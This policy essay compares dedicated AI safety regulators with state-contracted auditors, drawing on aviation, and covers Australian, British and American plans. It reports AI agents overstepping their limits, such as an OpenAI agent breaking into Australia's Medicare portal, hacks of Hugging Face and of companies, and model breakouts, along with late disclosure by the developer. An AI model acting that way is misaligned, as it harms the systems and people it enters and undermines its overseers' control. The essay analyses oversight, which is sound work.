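# Investigating AI risks: a dedicated safety regulator or private auditors hired by the state

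## Two ways for a state to investigate AI risks

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each knows a great deal about its own models that outsiders cannot see, including how it trained them, what its tests found and what has gone wrong inside the company. When a frontier model misbehaves, or its developer claims that it is safe, a government that wants to know the truth needs someone to investigate inside the company. The investigator may be a public official with a legal right to the company's records, or a researcher whom the company invited and can ask to leave.

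A government can investigate AI risks in two main ways. It can build a dedicated safety regulator, modeled on a civil aviation authority, or hire private auditors to investigate on its behalf. Outsiders have investigated AI developers only a handful of times, so most of the evidence on how the two compare comes from aviation, finance and pollution control.

The choice became pressing in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) got into systems they had no permission to enter. OpenAI agents breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test; and Anthropic reported breakouts by its own models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the companies largely decided for themselves what to report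 and when, since no US federal law clearly obliges them to report a breakout and none of the breakouts clearly reached the threshold in state laws. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes the outside inquiries that followed as limited and voluntary. It also notes that the European Union does not require an independent investigation even of the incidents that developers must report. Governments have since responded differently. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited "recent incidents" when he signed two laws about private AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). By November Australia was planning a regulator in response to the portal breach, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's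 breach* (2026).

### What there is to investigate

People use the word "investigation" for three different tasks, and each needs different evidence.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, often before release. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The tester needs the model itself, enough computing power to run it many times, and people who know how to draw out behaviour that the model does not readily show. Even then, the result can mislead. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, reports that assessors still find it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what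 they want to measure.

An audit checks a developer's systems, records or claims against a stated standard. In Illinois, under an act that the governor signed on 6 July 2026, large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, covering cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Each year they must also retain an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect at the start of 2027, so nobody has done one of these audits yet. An auditor will need to read what the company promised and find out whether its staff do it, which testing the model would not show. Brundage and colleagues note that harm can come from a model that the company never releases, or from thieves who steal one, and a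 test of the released product would miss both. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

An incident investigation looks for causes after something has gone wrong. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits; a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. After the Medicare portal breach, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) carried out a quick inquiry. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that OpenAI had disclosed the breach too slowly and through an inadequate channel, and that the government's own procedures were better suited to dealing with malicious hackers than with an event of this kind. The inquiry focused on the official response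 and on what Australia should change. To find out why an agent acted as it did, investigators need the logs of its actions and reasoning, which are on the developer's servers. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve.

The legal definition of an incident determines whether anyone investigates at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents but adds that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents". Fischer and Presta think the term arguably excludes the Hugging Face hack, which killed and injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. In non-binding guidance, the European Commission has said that the term does include cybersecurity breaches.

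Legislators and researchers do not use any of these words consistently. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" broadly, to include exploratory testing and continuous monitoring. California's two new laws define it more narrowly. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a "covered AI audit" is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore do everything the law requires without investigating why an agent escaped from a test. So a promise of "independent audits" may cover only one of the three tasks.

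### Four arrangements

A dedicated regulator is a permanent public body, created by statute, that works mainly on AI safety and can issue binding decisions. The closest existing example is the EU's AI Office, although it is part of the European Commission and not a separate authority. It gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can demand access to frontier models, and it has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. The British and American testing bodies are AI safety or security institutes (AISIs), which are also part of government but usually have no power to regulate.

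A state-contracted auditor is a private firm or nonprofit that the state selects and instructs to examine a developer, regardless of who pays. Officials write the contract, which sets the questions, the deadline and the confidentiality rules. The auditor has only the access that the developer agrees to give or that the law lets the state require. It reports its findings to the officials, who decide how to respond. A public body therefore still needs experts to write the instructions and understand the report, although hiring auditors reduces the number that the state must employ.

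A private auditor hired by the state differs from a licensed auditor, which the state approves but the developer under examination usually chooses and pays. Several US laws and bills use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for a licensed auditor. California has chosen this approach. By 1 January 2028, its Government Operations Agency must take the steps prescribed by law for selecting and regulating IVOs, which have to show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The companion law sets up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from then on bars anyone who is not on it from doing a covered audit. California thus decides who may audit, which is a much smaller decision than sending a particular auditor into a particular company with a list of questions.

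A voluntary investigation is an outside inquiry that a developer invites and whose terms it can set. The best-known case is the study of the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI asked two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to carry out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the published text, but not a general description of the scope and terms.

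| Arrangement | Who picks the investigator? | Who pays? | Who controls publication? | Who can act on the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated regulator | The legislature creates the body; the body assigns its own staff | Taxpayers, or the industry through compulsory fees | The regulator, within the secrecy rules in its statute | The regulator, through binding decisions |
| State-contracted auditor | The state | The state, or the developer if the law lets the state pass on the bill | The state, under the contract and the law | The public body that hired the auditor, as far as its own powers reach |
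| Licensed auditor | Usually the developer, from a list that the state approves | Usually the developer | The developer and the auditor, beyond any minimum that the law sets | The developer; a public authority only if another law gives it the power |
| Voluntary investigation | The developer | The developer, a donor or the investigator | The developer, as far as the agreement allows | The developer |

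These are the usual arrangements, and a statute can alter any of them. If a legislature told a state agency to instruct licensed auditors and assign them to developers, they would in effect become state-contracted auditors. The state picks a state-contracted auditor, as it would pick a regulator's chief, but that auditor has no more power than a licensed one to order a developer to change anything.

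### Four criteria

Comparing these arrangements requires criteria that a reader can check against a statute, a budget or a contract. The word "independent" is not enough, because it appears in the title of nearly every scheme, including those the developer pays for.

An investigator's independence depends on who can give or withhold its appointment, fee, budget, next contract or next job. One test is whether the developer controls any of these. Stein and colleagues argue that, in theory, an auditor appointed by the state has a reason to do good work, because the state may appoint it again, while an auditor selected by the company has the same kind of reason to be lenient. They add that in practice many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting services. A public regulator can also be influenced by the ministers who set its budget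 and by companies that may later want to hire its staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for freedom from political as well as commercial influence, and for a waiting period when people move between industry and audit work in either direction.

Expertise includes staff who can run and interpret tests on a frontier model, the software they have for testing, and the computing power they can afford, and most of this can be counted. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR used up $400,000 of computing on a single inquiry, and the developer provided it for free. An investigator without such a gift would have to budget for that computing.

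Enforcement consists of the power to compel evidence and the power to change conduct, and an investigator may have one without the other. The main questions about evidence are whether the investigator can demand documents, interviews and access to the model, and what happens to a developer that refuses. The main question about conduct is who can order a repair, stop a release or impose a fine after the investigation. Stein and colleagues treat access to evidence as a quality of the auditor, alongside its competence and resources. But an investigator with a right to access differs from one who is invited, even if both see the same files this year, because a developer can decline to repeat the invitation.

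Accountability depends on who can review and correct the investigator. Investigators may pass a dangerous model or condemn a sound one, so it matters whether the developer can appeal, whether a court or legislature can reopen the matter, and whether anyone can remove an investigator who does the job badly. California will require each IVO to report every year to the state agency and the legislature. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The new body could hold auditors to account, for example by withdrawing their accreditation.

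This last criterion is in tension with independence, because anyone with the power to correct an investigator usually has some power to punish one. A minister who can dismiss the head of a regulator for incompetence might also dismiss them over an embarrassing finding. Whether that power is a safeguard or a threat depends largely on which grounds for dismissal the statute allows and whether a court can check that the minister kept to them.

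## How civil aviation authorities regulate and investigate

A civil aviation authority has most of the powers that a dedicated AI regulator would want. It sets safety standards, approves aircraft designs, licenses airlines, inspects them for as long as they operate, and can ground a type of aircraft. The US authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, and Britain's is the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), a public corporation.

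Congress approves the FAA's budget, most of which comes from a trust fund that collects taxes on airline tickets, fuel and air freight. The CAA relies mainly on charges to the companies and people it regulates. Disputes in Congress over spending can therefore leave the FAA short of money, while the CAA is more exposed to a slump in air travel.

### From first design to grounding

The manufacturer of a new airliner must agree with the FAA on which rules the design has to meet. The FAA calls this list of rules the certification basis, and drawing it up is the second of seven phases in the FAA's *How it Works* (2026). Most of these rules already exist. One requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets in its guidance as about one in a billion flight hours. If the design includes something the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for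 it or accepts another feature that makes the aircraft equally safe.

The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each rule, listing the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show that the aircraft complies. FAA staff decide whether that evidence would be good enough before the manufacturer collects it. Later, FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches its drawings, and the agency authorises and oversees the official flight tests. The manufacturer does most of the testing, so much of the FAA's influence comes from having agreed in advance what evidence is needed. Finally, the FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. Any later major change needs its own approval, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*.

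Because a factory can build a good design badly, the FAA audits a manufacturer's organisation, plant and quality system before granting it a production certificate. The holder can then get an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft without proving anything further. A manufacturer without a production certificate has to present every aircraft for inspection. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency normally stops these inspections after six months, and its limited resources may cause delays.

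The airline needs a licence too. Before it may carry passengers, the FAA reviews its managers, manuals, training and maintenance, and watches its demonstration flights. In Britain the CAA issues the equivalent, an air operator certificate. The CAA also took over certifying aircraft designs from the EU's aviation safety agency when Britain left it at the end of 2020.

The FAA can suspend or revoke any of these certificates, and its inspectors keep visiting factories and airlines. If it finds an unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify them. Nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply. A directive can also ground a whole type. The FAA used one to ground the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after lithium batteries failed on two aircraft, and it let the 787 fly again about three months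 later with a redesigned battery system.

Pilots and companies can appeal an order that takes away their certificate. The appeal goes to a separate federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose judges must hold a hearing on an emergency order within 30 days. The NTSB received 284 certificate appeals in 2025, including 68 emergency cases, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

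### Why a separate body investigates accidents

The NTSB also hears appeals, but its main job is to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and decide the probable cause. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave that task to the Department of Commerce, which also regulated flying. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as an independent agency within the new Department of Transportation, then moved it out of the department in 1974, reasoning that an accident might expose faults in the department's own regulation.

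On 29 January 2025, for example, an Army helicopter hit a passenger jet approaching Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the design of the airspace, which the FAA managed, posed an "intolerable risk" to aviation safety. If the FAA had run the investigation, its staff would have had to make that finding about their own employer.

It is harder to show how many lives the separation has saved. In *Divided by Design*, a history thesis at Drew University, Woolard (2026) argues that the separation was necessary for the long fall in US accident rates, since the steepest declines coincided with reforms of government oversight. But jet engines, better navigation and better training arrived over the same decades, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the reforms.

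International rules also require this separation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The convention's *Annex 13*, on accident investigation, requires each state to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. ICAO added the requirement to establish such an authority only in 2016. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is separate from the CAA but is part of the Department for Transport, so it is closer to ministers than the NTSB is.

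In some recent aviation cases that may have involved deliberate attacks, governments ended an investigation early or handed it to another organisation, and the final safety report came late or not at all. ICAO responded in March 2026 with an amendment to its rules that applies from November 2028. It includes guidance suggesting that a government with a conflict of interest delegate the inquiry to another state or invite outside observers. It also clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay.

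### Prevention, and not blame

Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police and courts may run separate proceedings. The rule exists because people who expect a lawsuit or a prosecution have reason to keep quiet. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal Air and Space Law, says investigators get the chance to review crucial evidence because of this rule and their independence.

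American accident investigators can compel companies to cooperate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), National Transportation Safety Board inquiries have no adverse parties and do not determine anyone's liability, but investigators can subpoena witnesses and documents, enter the accident site and take away wreckage and records. An airline must preserve its records of the accident until the board releases them.

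States must also investigate serious incidents involving aircraft above 2,250 kilograms, which includes every airliner. Annex 13 defines a serious incident as one in which an accident was highly probable, and notes that the two differ "only in the result". Investigators can therefore learn from near misses, in which everyone involved survives and can explain what happened.

The NTSB has about 400 employees to handle some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and 500 in other forms of transport each year, according to its *The Party System*. It copes partly by admitting outside organisations, including the aircraft's manufacturer, as "parties" to an investigation. Only the FAA has a right to join, and the board chooses the others for technical expertise. Lawyers and insurers' representatives may not take part, and the board can expel a party that withholds information.

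Parties to an investigation, such as the manufacturer, help to gather the facts and check the factual report for accuracy. They may also submit their own view of the cause, which goes on the public file, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. This lets the board draw on the manufacturer's engineers without letting the manufacturer decide the findings. A party can still influence which facts the group collects and how it describes them, so the arrangement works only if the board's own staff know enough to notice an omission.

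### Recommendations without orders

After an investigation, the NTSB can make recommendations, but it cannot order a repair, change a rule or ground an aircraft. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation the board sends, and may refuse it but must give reasons. The board must publish both the recommendation and the answer.

Recipients of NTSB safety recommendations usually carry them out. By the end of 2025, the NTSB had closed more than 13,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and recipients had carried out 82% of them. The rate has changed little in decades. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) reports 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008.

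That percentage makes the FAA's record look better than it is, because it combines companies, states and federal agencies and leaves out recommendations that are still open. In 2025 the NTSB closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptably handled and six as unacceptably handled. Another 60 remained open, and the board considered the FAA's responses to them unacceptable.

The Washington collision shows how slowly the process can move. In March 2025 the NTSB made urgent recommendations about helicopter traffic near the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once. The final report, in early 2026, made 50 recommendations. The FAA told the trade publication The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven of the nearly three dozen addressed to it, and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on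 the open recommendations*, issued on 27 July, Homendy (2026) complained that many serious safety gaps were no closer to a solution and called for all 50 recommendations to be put into effect.

The next day, the Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedures for handling the board's recommendations. Its agencies must now meet the NTSB at least once a quarter, answer urgent recommendations within 30 days and tell the department's leadership about any serious disagreement. These steps make recommendations harder to ignore, but officials may still reject them.

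### Confidential reports and limited immunity

Investigators and regulators also need to hear about mistakes that nobody else saw. Since 1976 the US space agency, NASA, has run a confidential system through which pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and it has no power to punish anyone. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the FAA can still record the violation but will normally impose no fine or suspension. This immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or people whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A charity runs a similar confidential programme in Britain.

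Pilots lose very little by reporting under these terms, and the regulator learns of hazards before they kill anyone. But the reports help only if someone acts on them. According to AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, Homendy said the FAA had access to three years of voluntary safety reports before the Washington collision and did nothing with them.

### Delegation to the companies' own staff

The FAA delegates much of the work of checking a new airliner to people in the industry, chiefly through a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it set up in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). A company that obtains the authorisation forms a unit that makes findings on the FAA's behalf. The company typically employs and pays the unit's members.

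*Organization Designation Authorization*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the FAA to delegate engineering, manufacturing, operations, airworthiness and maintenance functions. For example, a unit at a manufacturer may find that part of a design complies with the rules, or issue the airworthiness certificate for a finished aircraft. The FAA itself issues the type certificate for a new airliner. The consultancy JDA Solutions, in *FAA’s lethargic Aircraft Certification must have IMMEDIATE HELP*, counts 79 companies and other organisations with an authorisation.

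Delegation is attractive mainly because it is efficient. The FAA is gradually replacing individual delegates with organisations because organisations take less effort to manage, according to *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association NATA. The danger is that delegates answer to both the FAA and the company that pays their salary. Congress tightened the rules in 2020 after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose certification had relied heavily on Boeing's own delegates.

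Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new delegate whom an aircraft designer selects, under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*. The agency issued revised procedures in November 2025. These forbid companies to interfere with delegates, allow delegates to speak directly to the FAA, and assign FAA advisers to delegates who work for aircraft designers, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*. The FAA also has a team that helps investigate alleged interference.

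An ODA delegate is therefore less independent than a licensed AI auditor would be. The auditor may depend on the developer for fees but works for a different firm. An AI regulator short of experts could easily still end up relying on delegates, since the people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that built it.

### How well the system would fit AI

An AI regulator that copied the FAA would start with a certification basis, but nobody has agreed on one for frontier models. The billion-hour rule is useful because engineers can estimate how often aircraft parts will fail. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of how often a model will try to escape from a test or help someone build a weapon. A regulator could partly get around this by negotiating special conditions for each new model. But the FAA uses special conditions to fill gaps in an extensive set of existing rules.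 For a frontier model, they would be nearly all of the requirements, and the developer would know far more than the officials about what those requirements should be.

Type certification also assumes that a design stays mostly the same, but AI developers keep training models after release, change their safeguards and give them new tools. A regulator could borrow the rule that major changes need separate approval, and define a major change by, for example, the amount of further training or new access to outside systems. Such a definition would be hard to write, because further training on a narrow task can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to change. An aircraft engineer can usually work out which systems a new part will affect.

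Use inside the company looks like a bigger problem, since a developer can put a model to work on its own research long before any customer sees it. Aviation offers a useful precedent here. An American manufacturer may not fly a new prototype without an experimental certificate, and its test pilots must stay over open water or thinly populated areas. An AI regulator could likewise require a permit before staff let a new model act on its own, and limit what the model could reach. The regulator would first have to know that the model existed, which is harder than noticing a prototype aircraft in flight because a model can run in a data centre without anyone outside the company knowing.

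Production approval has the weakest counterpart in AI. Two aircraft of the same design can differ. Boeing delivered a 737 to Alaska Airlines without four bolts meant to secure a fuselage panel, and the panel came off in flight in January 2024. Copies of an AI model are identical, but companies may run them differently. One may monitor a model closely while another removes its safeguards. The operator's licence is therefore a closer match. A regulator could license companies that run powerful models on a large scale, including the models' developers, and inspect how they control access and watch for misuse.

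Mandatory repairs and groundings would work well for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer could withdraw it from every user within hours, much faster than any airline could modify a fleet. They would be harder to enforce if the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. Unlike an airliner, a downloaded or stolen copy has no registration number, no owner and no national authority that can keep it on the ground. The regulator's most effective decision about a model with published weights would come before release, when it would have to rely on evaluations that are still unreliable.

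Accident investigation depends much less on mature standards. An investigator can find out why an agent broke into a government portal without first defining a safe model. Annex 13 also sets out which country leads an investigation that involves several, a question the Medicare breach raised because the victim was in Australia and the developer in the United States. If an American-built airliner crashed in Australia, Australia would lead the inquiry, and the United States would have a right to take part and a duty to pass on relevant information about the aircraft. No comparable treaty covers AI. An AI incident may also leave no wreckage for the public to see, so investigators would depend more heavily on rules requiring developers to report incidents and keep their logs.

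Confidential reporting would need more adaptation. Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards* describes a proposal by researchers at MIT and elsewhere to give limited immunity to people who report unsafe AI tools in health care, and to create an independent body like the NTSB to examine failures. Immunity makes sense for doctors, who, like pilots, can lose their licences. Engineers at a frontier developer have no licence and are more likely to fear dismissal, or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so they would need protection from their employer more than leniency from the regulator.

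Supporters of an aviation-style regulator can rightly reply that aviation also began without mature standards. Woolard describes the safety standards of the earliest years as largely informal and different from region to region. The Department of Commerce nevertheless issued its first type certificate in 1927, the year after Congress gave it authority over aviation, and the government improved the rules as it learned from accidents. A regulator can evidently start with crude requirements, but it may take a long time to get them right. The worst year on record for fatal accidents is still 1929, with 51, and the researchers whom Ouyang interviewed note that Congress built the present system of two separate bodies over decades.

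The reply is weaker if AI accidents do not resemble early air crashes. Those crashes were frequent, and each killed relatively few people, so officials had many chances to correct the rules before any single failure became a national disaster. If the worst AI accidents are rare and very large, a regulator cannot wait for them to happen before deciding what to require. It would have to learn from near misses, and developers still largely decide which of those to disclose.

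## Dedicated AI regulators planned in Australia, Britain and the United States

In November 2026 Australia's government announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator, and a committee of British MPs asked ministers for many of the powers that such a body would need. Within weeks, members of the US Congress put forward their strongest bills so far to create one. None of these bodies exists yet. This section starts with Australia because its plan grew out of a single well-documented incident, which can also be used to test the other proposals.

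### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme, and obtained both public and non-public data. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

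The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor, and ABC News reports that the information the agent took has since become public. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites the Guardian's reporting that the agent also entered three other systems.

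The prime minister's office learned of the breach roughly 92 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, having searched back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told nine days after the email arrived.

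A legal deadline for reporting incidents would therefore have shortened the 29 days but left most of the delay in place, because a developer can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that watches its agents less closely will also have less to report. The long gap before discovery is a reason to require developers to monitor agents during training and testing. OpenAI has voluntarily taken a step towards this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff could now stop training if a model reached the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon also said that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting.

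### Australia's plan

The Australian government asked for a rapid review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with several other agencies, including Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute, so officials were partly examining their own response. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It withheld the rest, apparently for national security reasons, but the department has since published it.

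By accepting the review's recommendations, the government committed itself to much less than Albanese announced the same day. On incident reporting, for instance, the review recommends only that the government "consider" a compulsory scheme with time limits. Albanese promised a regulator to enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation of their models. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and adapt as the government updated its standards. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

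Australia's AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, would test models, rather than the regulator. Ayres (2025), the industry minister, listed technical assessments, research and international work as parts of the institute's role. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that refused the tests, broke the standards or failed to report an incident quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

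There is a good case for this split, because developers may be more willing to show an unfinished model to scientists who cannot fine them, and the regulator would not need its own testing laboratory. But developers will be less willing if every finding goes straight to the regulator, so the law will have to specify which findings the institute passes on. The regulator would also depend on another department's experts for much of its evidence, and would have to defend their work whenever a developer challenged a penalty. The split assigns responsibility for testing and punishment, but not for investigating the cause of the next break-in by an AI agent.

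To address a similar worry about candour, the review's fourth recommendation asks the government to explore legal protection for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict how officials may use what a company tells them about a cyber attack, so that companies can ask for help without giving a regulator evidence to use against them. The protection resembles the limited immunity that American pilots get when they report a mistake. It is harder to apply here because the government also wants to punish companies that report late. One workable approach might be to protect the contents of a prompt report and penalise only the failure to make one.

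The government is considering criminal penalties too. OpenAI will not face any over the Medicare breach, and it is not clear that the breach broke any Australian law. Criminal offences usually depend on what a person intended or knew, and apparently nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to enter the portal. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The review therefore suggests a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

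Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery, under which a company can defend itself by proving it had adequate procedures. The wording suggested for AI seems to put the burden of proof on the prosecution instead. Prosecutors would have to show what a careful developer would have done to contain an agent in June 2026, when the industry had no agreed practice. The planned standards could help, since a court could treat a breach as evidence of inadequate precautions. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the Medicare breach would have broken the new laws. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the people in charge should be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough".

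Any Australian penalty has to reach companies whose staff, models and records are mostly in the United States. The government's main way of doing this is to set conditions on access to its market. Albanese had signalled such conditions in a speech on 15 July, before his government knew of the breach, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. They give Australia some power over any developer that sells there. But a developer can treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business, and it may leave if the cost gets too high. Its departure would hurt Australian customers and would not stop an agent in California from trying to get into an Australian website.

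Several other proposals try to increase that power by bringing developers into the country. The review recommends encouraging them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, explicitly to gain leverage. In October a parliamentary committee on AI proposed that companies be allowed to train models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to new ones. It also wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Its final report, in November, made more than 40 recommendations, including a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee still favoured conditions on training advanced models in the country. Such conditions would be fairly easy to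 enforce on a company with a data centre in Australia, but they bind only the companies that come, and each new condition gives a company another reason to train its models elsewhere.

Australia has experience regulating foreign technology companies. Since December 2025, its eSafety Commissioner, an office created in 2015, has enforced a ban on children under 16 holding accounts on popular social media platforms. This experience is only partly encouraging for AI regulation, because the commissioner can look into a social media company's millions of Australian accounts, whereas a model being trained abroad may leave no trace in Australia until it causes a problem there.

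### What British MPs recommended

Britain has a strong testing body but almost no law to back it. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, eleven MPs from three parties identify ten gaps in the country's arrangements for frontier AI. Their recommendations do not bind the government, which by convention replies to such reports within two months.

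Some of the gaps concern what officials can find out. Officials have no statutory right to examine a model, developers need not report incidents, nobody independently verifies the companies' safety claims, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Other gaps concern what developers may do. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, requires no evidence of safety before release, and has too few controls on training, containment and internal use. The MPs also want stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as the publication of a model's weights. After something has gone wrong, the state has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and victims lack adequate ways to get redress.

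The UK's AI Security Institute cannot fill these gaps, because it is not a regulator and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. The MPs praise its work but point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will give it access to new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when its assessment differs from their own. The last point matters most for the choice between a regulator and a testing body, because a developer could release a model even after the institute had told it the model was dangerous.

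Giving the institute the power to issue orders could fix this, but two of the committee's views are reasons for caution. First, it credits the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both. That might be harder if the same staff investigated breaches and imposed fines. Second, it insists that a government answerable to Parliament must decide how much risk society should accept. A scientist can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but has no special authority to decide how much help is too much. Neither point rules out a single body with separate divisions for science and enforcement. A statutory right of access would also make the developers' goodwill less important.

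A power to stop a model would give the institute more influence over developers even if officials rarely used it, because a developer that ignored a bad result could lose access to the British market. The power would be less effective against the models that most worry the MPs. They note that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish weights, which are difficult to control after release. A British order could block a hosted service in Britain but could not recall published weights. The committee therefore also wants international cooperation and a convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027.

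The MPs also worry that rules will become outdated, and say regulation must become more flexible. One of their proposals, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, may stay useful for longer than a list of tests. British employers have had a general duty of this kind since 1974. They must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and what is practicable changes as safety equipment improves. But developers may not learn what the duty required of them until a regulator or court decides that they fell short. The defined harms and risk thresholds that the committee calls for would give developers clearer instructions, but would probably need rewriting more often than the rest of the scheme.

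### Two American bills

Congress has direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the lack of such authority weakens the Australian and British plans. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three congressional bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

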